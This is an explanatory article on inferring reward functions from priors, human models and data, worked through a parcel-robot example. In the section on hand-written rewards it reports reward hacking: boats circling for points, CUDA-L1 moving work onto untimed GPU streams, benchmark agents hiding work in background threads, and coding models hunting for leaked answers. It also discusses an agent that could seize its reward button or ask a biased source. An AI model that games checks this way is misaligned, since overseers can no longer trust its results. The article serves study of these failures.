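# Learning a reward function from a prior and data instead of writing it by hand

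## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score, or reward, it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state, action or course of behaviour. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, control robots and write computer code. People usually write the reward function by hand, and they often get it wrong. Reward inference is the proposal to have the system work out the function instead. Designers supply a probability distribution over the rewards people might want (a prior), an account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and data. The system then calculates which rewards are likely.

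### A robot, a parcel and a rug

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the front door of a house to the kitchen. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the robot is and whether it holds a parcel. The *actions* are what the robot can do, such as stepping to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning means improving the policy. The designer writes a reward function that gives 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.

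The direct way to the kitchen takes four steps, and the second and third of them cross a rug. The way round the rug takes six. Designers usually want a delivery now to count for more than the same delivery later, so they *discount*: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps after the first by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

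r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the fourth step is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and a delivery on the sixth is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90, so the best policy crosses the rug.

But the robot's wheels are muddy, and the owner would gladly wait two more steps for a clean rug. Suppose the *intended reward*, which expresses what the owner wants, subtracts 2 for every step on the rug. The reward the designer wrote is a *proxy reward*. Under the intended reward, the direct route is worth only 7.29 − 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.87, while the route around the rug is still worth 5.90. The difference of 2.03 is the robot's *regret*, which is how much less intended reward its policy earns than the best possible policy would.

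The robot found the best policy for the reward it had, so a better learning algorithm would not have kept the mud off the rug. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward that somebody has supplied, and its theory doesn't explain where that reward should come from. Yet, as *MLREF* (2026) points out, the reward is the only part of the objective that is specific to the task, so the choice of reward determines what the agent learns.

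### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The obvious fix is to add a penalty to the reward for each step on the rug, but the designer then has to choose its size. In this house, any penalty above about 0.81 per step makes the robot go round the rug. Penalties of 1 and 4 therefore produce identical behaviour, and a designer watching the robot has no reason to prefer either. Suppose somebody then moves a bookcase, so that the way round takes twelve steps and a delivery by that route is worth about 3.14. With a penalty of 1 the robot now crosses the rug, while with a penalty of 4 it still goes round. Which is right depends on how much the owner minds mud compared with waiting, which the designer never had to consider. If the bookcase blocks the way round completely, a penalty of 5 gives crossing the rug a negative value, and the best policy is to stay at the front door for ever.

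A real house also contains a cat, a vase and a sleeping baby. The designer has to give each a weight relative to all the others, and anything the designer leaves out gets a weight of zero.

Even a task with one simple aim can have several unstated conditions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind survey of such failures, describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. People forget to write these conditions down because they take them for granted. Designers can also make mistakes about the world rather than the goal. A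 simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had assumed something false about the simulator's physics.

Designers also have a practical reason to make the reward more complicated than the goal. An agent that starts out acting at random may almost never deliver a parcel, and until it does, every policy looks equally bad. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how such sparse rewards slow learning, and why designers replace them with more informative ones that reward progress along the way. These extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose, ignoring the rug, that the designer of the parcel robot adds a bonus for every step towards the kitchen but forgets to penalize steps away from it. With a bonus of 2 the robot still delivers the parcel, but with a bonus of 3 it does better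 by pacing back and forth outside the kitchen with the parcel, for a total of about 18.5 against 17.6 for delivering. A known form of bonus avoids this because it takes away, when the agent leaves a state, whatever the agent gained by entering it, but a designer has to know to use it.

The best-known case of an agent going in circles for points comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play it. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle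 and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the proxy reward without doing what was intended. The researchers had reason to trust the score, since points and racing plausibly go together among people who are trying to win a race. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds a definition on this observation. A proxy can work for some ordinary range of behaviour, but pursuing it can take the agent outside that range, where it does worse at the true objective. The strength of the optimiser also matters. A weaker agent might never have found the lagoon and might have finished the race instead. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that getting the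 specification right may matter more as algorithms improve, since a very good algorithm can exploit a slight error that a poor one would miss.

Even a reward that seems objective can be exploited. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a system that rewrites code for graphics processors to make it run faster, with measured speed as the reward. But the benchmark, KernelBench, timed only the processor's main stream, which is its default queue of work. The system learned to write programs that opened extra streams and did the computing there, where it wasn't timed. Of 250 generated programs, 82 did this, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer. The system also lowered the values of the task's own parameters, which made the code look faster without improving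 it.

Agents can find new ways to exploit a known loophole. When *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark for the same kind of code, agents again kept work out of the measured running time, now also by using background threads and a stream that one software feature creates implicitly and some libraries do not account for. To protect this single measurement, the benchmark now has defences that include checks for timer tampering, fresh copies of the inputs between runs and a separate process for each submission.

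How often AI models behave this way varies widely from model to model. In tasks where models use software tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hard problems seem to encourage the behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models difficult, unseen problems, and nearly every model it tested tried to find the answer instead of deriving it, for instance by searching a project's history for the official fix, though the study did not cover the GPT or Qwen models. It attributes this to the models learning the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer, then continuing to try it in environments that did not. If that is right, fixing a faulty reward afterwards does not remove the behaviour that models have already learned from it.

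Designers mostly cope by trial and error. They train the agent, watch it, change a number in the reward and train it again. *MLREF*, which uses language models to design rewards, describes a formal version of this search. A policy is trained on each candidate reward, and the search keeps the reward whose policy does best on a separate "fitness function" that measures success at the task. This automates much of the trial and error, but somebody still has to supply the fitness function, and a designer who could write one for the muddy rug would already have most of what a good reward needs.

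### When writing the reward works well

Many tasks have a correct reward that anyone can write down. In Go, it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, using only this reward and the rules. After about three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. When the reward is correct, the inventiveness that sent the boat into the lagoon is useful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which an earlier AlphaGo played against Lee and which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

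Tasks with a checkable answer are similar. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but the user still normally has to supply a scoring program. A language model rewrites programs, the scoring program ranks them, and the better ones go into the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which took a few hours at most to set up. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and equalled it in another 36. Outside mathematics, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve discovered a scheduling rule that continuously recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

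Even here the scores needed care. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". If a condition should hold everywhere and the scoring program checks it only at certain points, the search can find a solution that satisfies the check and breaks the condition in between. One of their problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. To hunt for a counterexample, they scored polygons by how nearly equal the four best-matched distances from each corner were. On its own that invites an obvious trick, since corners bunched tightly together are all at almost the same distance from a faraway one. So they fixed the polygon's overall size and divided the error by the square of its shortest side, which makes bunching expensive. (The search found no counterexample.)

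That patch was possible because experts knew exactly what a genuine counterexample would be and could recognise a fake. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks still left to the mathematician. Nobody has such an exact definition of considerate driving or a tidy house to check a score against.

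### Writing, copying or inferring

Instead of writing a reward, the designer could use *imitation* to get the robot to go round the rug. The designer records the owner carrying parcels and trains a policy to do in each state what the owner did. OpenAI suggested this for CoastRunners, since nearly all people try to complete the course and an agent that copied them would too. However, the policy can repeat the owner's mistakes, and it has little to go on in situations the owner never met.

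*Reward inference* can start from the same recordings, but it treats them as evidence about what the owner wants. The owner walked six steps when four would have been enough. If the owner discounts as the robot does and chose well, something about the direct route must lower the reward by at least 0.81 for each step on the rug. The system infers a reward that would explain such choices, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning or planning to find a policy for it. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) when the evidence is observed behaviour. Other evidence can also be used, such as people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. A large part of the case for inferring a reward, instead of learning a policy by imitation, is that the reward can still guide the robot after somebody has moved the furniture.

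An inferred reward can also be wrong, and an agent will exploit its errors as readily as those in a handwritten one. OpenAI's suggestions for the boat included inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but Clark and Amodei noted that this might fail. An agent that had learned from racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

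## What is the argument for inferring the reward instead?

The owner of the parcel robot can show it how to deliver a parcel without muddying the rug, and can say which of two deliveries went better. Neither requires putting a number on how bad mud is. The argument for reward inference builds on this:

1. For many tasks, people cannot reliably write the intended reward.
2. What people do, and how they judge outcomes, is evidence about the intended reward.
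3. A system with a prior over possible rewards, and a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, can use this evidence to work out which rewards are likely.
4. Therefore, designers do not need to supply the reward itself.

Strictly, the conclusion is only that designers don't have to write the reward by hand. Anyone who recommends inference must also believe that the prior and the model of human behaviour are easier to get right than a handwritten reward, which is harder to show.

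### What designers supply instead

A designer who writes the reward by hand commits to one function, say 10 for a delivery and −2 for each step on the rug. In reward inference, the designer instead supplies a set of *candidate rewards*, perhaps every function that gives 10 for a delivery and subtracts between 0 and 5 for each step on the rug. The *prior* gives the probability of each penalty before any evidence. The *human model* describes how the owner would behave under each penalty, for instance by taking the better route nine times out of ten. The data might be recordings of the owner's trips, answers to questions about pairs of routes, or even a handwritten reward, which the system can treat as evidence of what its writer meant. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the human model and the data into a *posterior*, a new probability for each candidate.

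So nobody has to choose the penalty, but the designer still has to think to include the rug in the candidate reward functions. If none of them includes the cat, no amount of footage of the owner stepping round the cat can give it any weight.

### From control theory to driving lessons

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the idea to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. Engineers normally choose a measure of performance and then look for the best rule for controlling a machine. In 1964 Kalman started from the rule and asked which measures of performance would make it the best one. He answered this for simple systems with linear dynamics, a single control and a quadratic penalty.

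The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought a similar question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, partly because nobody can directly observe the rewards that people and animals pursue. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, proposed that a solution could let a machine learn a skill from an expert, or let a scientist find out what a natural system is optimizing.

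Ng and Russell also found that many rewards explain the same behaviour, a problem the field still faces. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a person might do. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that are zero in most states and under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. These preferences act partly as a prior. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir made the prior explicit, combining it with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

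In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, lane choice and much else. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could confidently write a reward for "driving well". But they could list what matters. Their method describes each state by a list of features φ, such as the car's lane and whether it has just hit something, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ, with unknown weights w.

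For a policy π, μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted totals for each feature. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of feature weights. If a policy has the same feature totals as the expert, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If its totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected reward is also within ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

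The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls to ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and that some mixture of its policies does almost as well as the expert. They did not prove that it finds the expert's weights, but it often doesn't need them to do almost as well.

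To test the algorithm, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in a simulator in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, giving collisions a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive weight for the nasty one. The evidence is informal, since there was no true reward to measure against and the researchers picked the final policies by inspection. But it shows that the method learns what the demonstrator is trying to do, even when other people wouldn't want it.

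### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) took up inference for a different purpose. Dewey wanted to know what it would take to design an agent far more intelligent than people that would go on acting as its designers intended. His "value learner" has a pool of possible *utility functions*, which play the role of reward functions but score a whole history at once. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

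Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) × [ Σ_U P₂(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here h is a complete history, everything the agent does and observes from start to finish, and U(h) is the score that one utility function in the pool gives it. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the evidence in that history. The sum in brackets is the history's average score across the pool. P₁(h | past, a) is the probability that h occurs if the agent, given its past, now does a. The outer sum averages this score over all possible futures.

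Suppose the parcel robot has two utility functions in its pool, one with no penalty for mud and one with a penalty of 2 per step on the rug, and gives each a probability of one half. Crossing the rug is worth 7.29 under the first and 3.87 under the second, for an average of 5.58. Going round is worth 5.90 under both, so the robot goes round. It would cross only if the probability that the owner minds mud fell below about 0.41. Both functions give 10 for a delivery, which puts them on a common scale. The average would mean little without a common scale, because multiplying a utility function by 100 doesn't change the behaviour that maximises it but makes it dominate the average.

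Dewey compared value learners with two other designs. One is an agent that maximizes an external reward signal, such as a person pressing a button. Its designers must ensure that the signal always matches what they want, and a very capable agent could get more reward by seizing the button. The other is an agent with a single built-in utility function. It has no such reason to seize the button, because it judges that plan by its existing utility function, but its designers must write the whole function correctly in advance. A value learner needs an account of what counts as evidence about the right utility function, but not a finished function or a button that stays trustworthy. In the abstract of an April 2011 draft, Dewey concluded that the design conditions are "in some ways less demanding".

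The designer must choose both probability functions in the formula, and a bad choice of P₂ can bring back something like the button problem. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's proposal, explains that the agent evaluates each future using the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. Suppose the robot can ask either the owner or the owner's small child whether mud matters, and P₂ treats any answer as true. The child always says that mud is fine. If the owner is equally likely to say yes or no, asking the owner gives an average score of about 6.60, because half the time the robot will have to go round the mud. Asking the child gives 7.29, so the robot asks the child.

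Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when some agents have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the example, a better P₂ would not depend on the child's answer, which is the same whatever the owner wants.

Russell later turned the idea into three principles for designing machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell emphasised the uncertainty because a machine that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

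### Advantages over copying behaviour

Abbeel and Ng have the system learn a reward from the people it watches, rather than copy them, because reinforcement learning as a field treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Their own grid experiment shows how a succinct reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The grid had 128 by 128 squares, so a policy had to specify a move for each of 16,384 squares, while the reward was only 64 numbers, one for each block of squares. Learning the reward gave close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's moves took far more. The setup favoured inference, though, because the reward really was a weighted sum of the features the algorithm received, and the algorithm could plan with an exact model of how moves turn out, which the copying methods did not use.

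One argument for inferring the reward is that it transfers to new circumstances better than a policy, which reflects both what a person wants and the circumstances in which they pursued it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment, such as actions becoming less reliable, can make a policy unsuitable while the reward function still applies.

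But the system has to know the reward well enough to choose the best route. The owner's detour showed only that the penalty for mud was at least 0.81 per step. Once the bookcase makes the way round twelve steps long, the best route depends on whether the penalty is above or below about 2.4, and the old recordings contain no evidence about which it is.

A robot that infers the reward can also do better than the person who demonstrated the task. Suppose the owner dislikes mud but absent-mindedly crosses the rug on one trip in five. A robot that copies these proportions earns 5.50 per delivery on average, while one that infers the penalty and plans its own route goes around the rug every time and earns 5.90. This works only if the crossings count as mistakes under the robot's model of the owner.

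Rohin Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that many uses of inverse reinforcement learning are forms of imitation, which at best match human performance. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, for example, is about matching human performance. Shah uses the term "ambitious value learning" for the more demanding aim of finding a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system could achieve it better than they can.

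### How well the premises hold

People can write the reward by hand for Go and, with care, for many mathematical searches. Driving is harder, and aims that concern the world at large are harder still. The essay *AGI will have learnt utility functions* argues that, for nearly any goal people would want an artificial general intelligence to have, it is extremely difficult or impossible to build in a function that gives a consistent score to any state of the world. It concludes that the system will have to learn its utility function.

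People's behaviour gives some evidence about what they want, and that evidence can be quite indirect. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot that learns from the state of a room when it arrives. An intact vase suggests that the resident cares about it, because a resident pursuing most other goals would have broken it. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence that the resident wants dust there, since dust settles without anyone's effort.

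There may not always be one reward for the evidence to point to. A reader commenting on Shah's post objected that people with different life experiences would end up with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a person's true utility function is doomed. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an overview of the field, adds that an advanced AI could change people's values. This problem matters a great deal for Dewey's agent but hardly at all for a parcel robot.

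No computer could carry out Dewey's calculation in a realistic world, because it would have to consider every possible future and every utility function in the pool. Practical methods work with far fewer possibilities. For example, Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had 15 features. Shah lists other problems that disappear only with unlimited data and computing power, such as a system acting on a utility function before it has finished learning it, or encountering situations where the learned function no longer holds.

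### Has the specification only moved?

The most general objection is that inferring the reward only replaces one difficult thing to write down with another. A commenter on Shah's post presented this as an imaginary argument. The defender proposes using data to specify what people want, because they fail when they try to write it down directly. The critic expects all the same problems. The defender answers that human values are complicated, but an instruction to learn them from data is short. The critic replies that the instruction is long, because it has to define what counts as the human, account for people's inconsistency, and choose among the many goals that fit the same actions. If designers make those choices badly, the system will exploit the mistake just as it would exploit a bad reward. Shah largely agreed, and thought that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong goal.

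Petersen (2020) arrives at a similar problem through philosophy in *Machines learning values*. A system seems to need some further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. In reward inference, that standard is the prior and the human model, which people have to supply.

The usual reply is that a rough prior may be easier to get right than an exact reward. The robot using Dewey's formula goes round the rug whether its designer puts the chance that the owner minds mud at 50% or 95%. But a handwritten penalty can also be somewhat off without changing the robot's route. The real advantage of a prior over a fixed penalty is that the robot can correct it with data, such as observations of the owner, as long as the prior gives the true reward some probability to begin with.

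Inferring the reward helped Abbeel and Ng because they could list the features that matter in driving but could not say how to weigh them against each other. Their algorithm needed only the list from them, and the list did not have to be perfect. If no weighted sum of the features exactly matches the true reward, the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the largest difference between the true reward and the closest weighted sum.

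The reply is weaker for the human model. Suppose the owner walks round the rug out of habit, but the model treats every choice as deliberate. Each new recording then makes the robot more confident in a penalty that does not exist. More recordings will not expose the mistake, because someone who minds mud and someone with that habit can behave identically.

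## How do a prior and data produce a reward?

Reward inference turns a prior into a posterior with Bayes' rule:

P(r | data) ∝ P(data | r) × P(r)

Here r is one candidate reward, P(r) is its prior probability, P(r | data) is its posterior probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The human model gives the *likelihood*, P(data | r), which is the probability that a person who wanted r would have behaved as recorded in the data. The system multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posterior probabilities add to 1.

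### A model of imperfect choice

Suppose the human model assumed that people always take the best option. One absent-minded walk across the rug would then give every large mud penalty a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could bring those penalties back. Most methods instead assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing option c is

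P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the total reward of option c under the candidate r, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, including c itself. The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula by imagining a person who settles for options that are good enough. If we know only how far the person's choices fall short of the best on average, the formula gives the distribution that requires no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

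Doubling every reward has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling β, so a designer has to fix the scale of the rewards. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) does this by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1. A designer could instead fix the weight of one feature.

### The rug example in numbers

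To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the discounting used in the earlier examples and the 10 for a delivery, which both routes earn. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, which fixes the scale, and each square of rug subtracts a further w. Crossing the rug takes four steps and touches two rug squares, for a reward of −4 − 2w. Going around takes six steps, for a reward of −6. The robot considers three penalties, w = 0, 1 or 3, and β is 1.

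If w = 0, the chance that the owner goes around is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)) = 0.119. If w = 1, the routes are equally good and the chance is 0.5. If w = 3, the chance is 0.982. The table shows how two priors change when the robot sees the owner go around, once and then three times.

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of going around | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| **Uniform prior** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
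| After one walk around | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| After three walks around | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| **Prior that doubts the penalty** | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After one walk around | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| After three walks around | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

With the uniform prior, the equal prior probabilities cancel, and the posterior for w = 3 after one walk is 0.982 / (0.119 + 0.5 + 0.982) = 0.61. With the doubtful prior, the three products are 0.80 × 0.119 = 0.095, 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 and 0.05 × 0.982 = 0.049, so the posterior for w = 3 is 0.049 / 0.219 = 0.22. For three walks, the robot cubes each likelihood because it treats the owner's choices as independent given the reward.

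After one walk, the most probable penalty depends on which of the two priors is used. After three walks, it is the same for both, and after ten, w = 3 has a probability above 0.99 under either prior.

Now suppose the owner crosses the rug after walking around it three times. Starting from the uniform prior, these four choices give a posterior of 0.02, 0.77 and 0.21. Someone with a penalty of 3 would cross less than one time in fifty, so a single crossing is strong evidence against w = 3 but doesn't rule it out. The strength of the evidence depends on β. At β = 0.1, people choose almost at random, so one walk around would only move the uniform prior to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39.

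### Other kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to any behaviour that amounts to choosing among options, which they call a *reward-rational choice*. The designer specifies the set of options and a *grounding function* ψ (psi), which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The formula then uses r(ψ(c)) in place of r(c), because a reward function scores what the robot does, not sentences or button presses.

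For demonstrations, the options are all the routes the person could have taken, and each route stands for itself. Nobody lists these routes, so the designer has to guess them. If a chair was blocking the rug that day, the owner's detour is no evidence about mud, but a robot that counts the direct route as an option will still raise its estimate of w. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the formula often can't be applied directly to demonstrations because it needs a large, possibly infinite, set of choices.

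For comparisons, the robot shows the owner two routes, A and B, and asks which is better. There are exactly two options, and the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A preferred to B | r) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers of language models now use it to train reward models for text. The rug example has only two routes, so preferring the route around the rug gives the same posterior as walking it. With more routes, a demonstration usually carries more information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal can rule out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, since the person could have gone somewhere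 else. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

A person gives a correction by pushing a robot arm off its planned path. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. The push moves the arm at one moment, and the grounding function smoothly bends the rest of the path to fit, keeping the start and end fixed. The system then infers that the bent path is probably better than the paths other pushes would have produced. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version that compares the corrected path only with the robot's own. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can also change the scene instead of pushing the robot, much as the owner might roll up the rug.

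Switching a robot off is evidence about the reward because the person could have done nothing instead. Doing nothing counts as choosing the route the robot was about to take, and switching it off counts as choosing the route so far followed by standing still. Suppose the robot heads straight for the rug and the owner switches it off after the first step. If a delivery is again worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, stopping is worth −1 and carrying on is worth 6 − 2w. The chance of the owner pressing the button is 0.001 if w = 0, 0.007 if w = 1 and 0.269 if w = 3. Starting from the uniform prior, one press raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.97, compared with 0.61 after one walk around the rug. The press is stronger evidence because the owner gave up a whole delivery to keep the robot off the rug.

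Pressing the button is a mistake under all three candidates and would be right only if w were above 3.5. The robot becomes nearly certain that w = 3 because that is the least bad explanation among the three it considers.

Even the state of a room can be evidence about the reward. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the earlier reasoning about the unbroken vase into an algorithm. It calculates the likelihood of the room's current state under a candidate reward by adding up the probabilities of every past that could have led to it. (Jeon and colleagues recast this as a choice among possible present states, with a slightly different formula.) In one small simulated world, a basket that had started empty held two apples, and the robot inferred that it should harvest apples, although nobody had given it a task. In another, a toy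 train was still running and one of two spare batteries was gone. The robot inferred that someone wanted the train to run, so it put in the other battery. Two methods that penalize side effects let the train stop.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would sensibly have taken. An unbroken vase was then no evidence that anyone cared about it, so the robot broke it. In all these tests, the researchers gave the algorithm hand-picked features and an exact model of how the world changes.

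Instructions and handwritten rewards fit the scheme too. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have chosen a different sentence. The robot can infer this by considering the other sentences the person could have used. For a handwritten reward, the alternatives are the other rewards the designer might have written, and each represents the behaviour it produces in the situations the designer had in mind.

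A system can combine all these sources by multiplying their likelihoods, if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues add that when people can respond in several ways, the type of response they choose is also evidence. For example, an owner who could have nudged the robot aside but switched it off presumably thought stopping was better than any nudge.

### Sampling from the posterior

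With three candidates, you can work out the whole posterior by hand. But if each of 100 squares can have any reward between −1 and 1, there are too many candidates to list. The likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because how good an action is depends on what the person can do afterwards.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each recorded action as a separate Boltzmann-rational choice. In place of r(c) they use Q*(s, a), the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Finding Q* for even one candidate reward means solving a planning problem. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, therefore moves through the candidates in small steps and reuses its work:

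1. Pick a reward at random and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best. If not, update it, which usually takes only a little extra planning.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move to the proposed reward with probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.
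5. Return to step 2.

This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that in the long run visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. It never needs the sum over all candidates, because that sum cancels in the ratio. In the rug example, after one observed walk around the rug and with a uniform prior, a proposed move from w = 1 to w = 3 always succeeds, while the reverse move succeeds with probability 0.5 / 0.982 = 0.51. The random walk therefore spends about twice as long at w = 3 as at w = 1, which matches the posterior.

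Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts who acted well but not perfectly. The rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

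### Average or most probable reward?

The posterior contains many possible rewards, but the robot still has to choose one route. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the posterior's average reward has the lowest expected regret. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward.

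In the rug example, the doubtful prior leaves w = 0 as the most probable penalty after one walk around, so a robot that acts on the most probable reward crosses the rug. But the average penalty is 1.013 before rounding, which makes the average reward −6.03 for crossing and −6 for going around. A robot that uses the average goes around, because the average includes the 22% chance that the owner minds mud a great deal.

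The posterior's average reward can also produce the wrong policy. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to take the first action everywhere. Choi and Kim supplied this policy as data, left only the two end rewards unknown, and centred the prior for each on its true value. The best policy for the average reward took the wrong action at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also took the wrong action in the next state. The most probable reward gave the right policy with both priors.

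Choi and Kim say this happens because the average includes infinitely many rewards that would have produced behaviour different from that in the data. But their example makes the average look a little worse than it should, because they also limited the rewards to between 0 and 1. This cuts off parts of the two bell-shaped priors and moves their averages to about 0.47 and 0.54, far from the true values of 0.1 and 1.

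Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds here, because it concerns regret averaged over the posterior and allows the policy to be wrong for a particular true reward. In larger grid tests with a Gaussian prior, the most probable reward gave better policies than the average in all four settings where Choi and Kim report both. With a uniform prior, it gave worse policies in one of the four.

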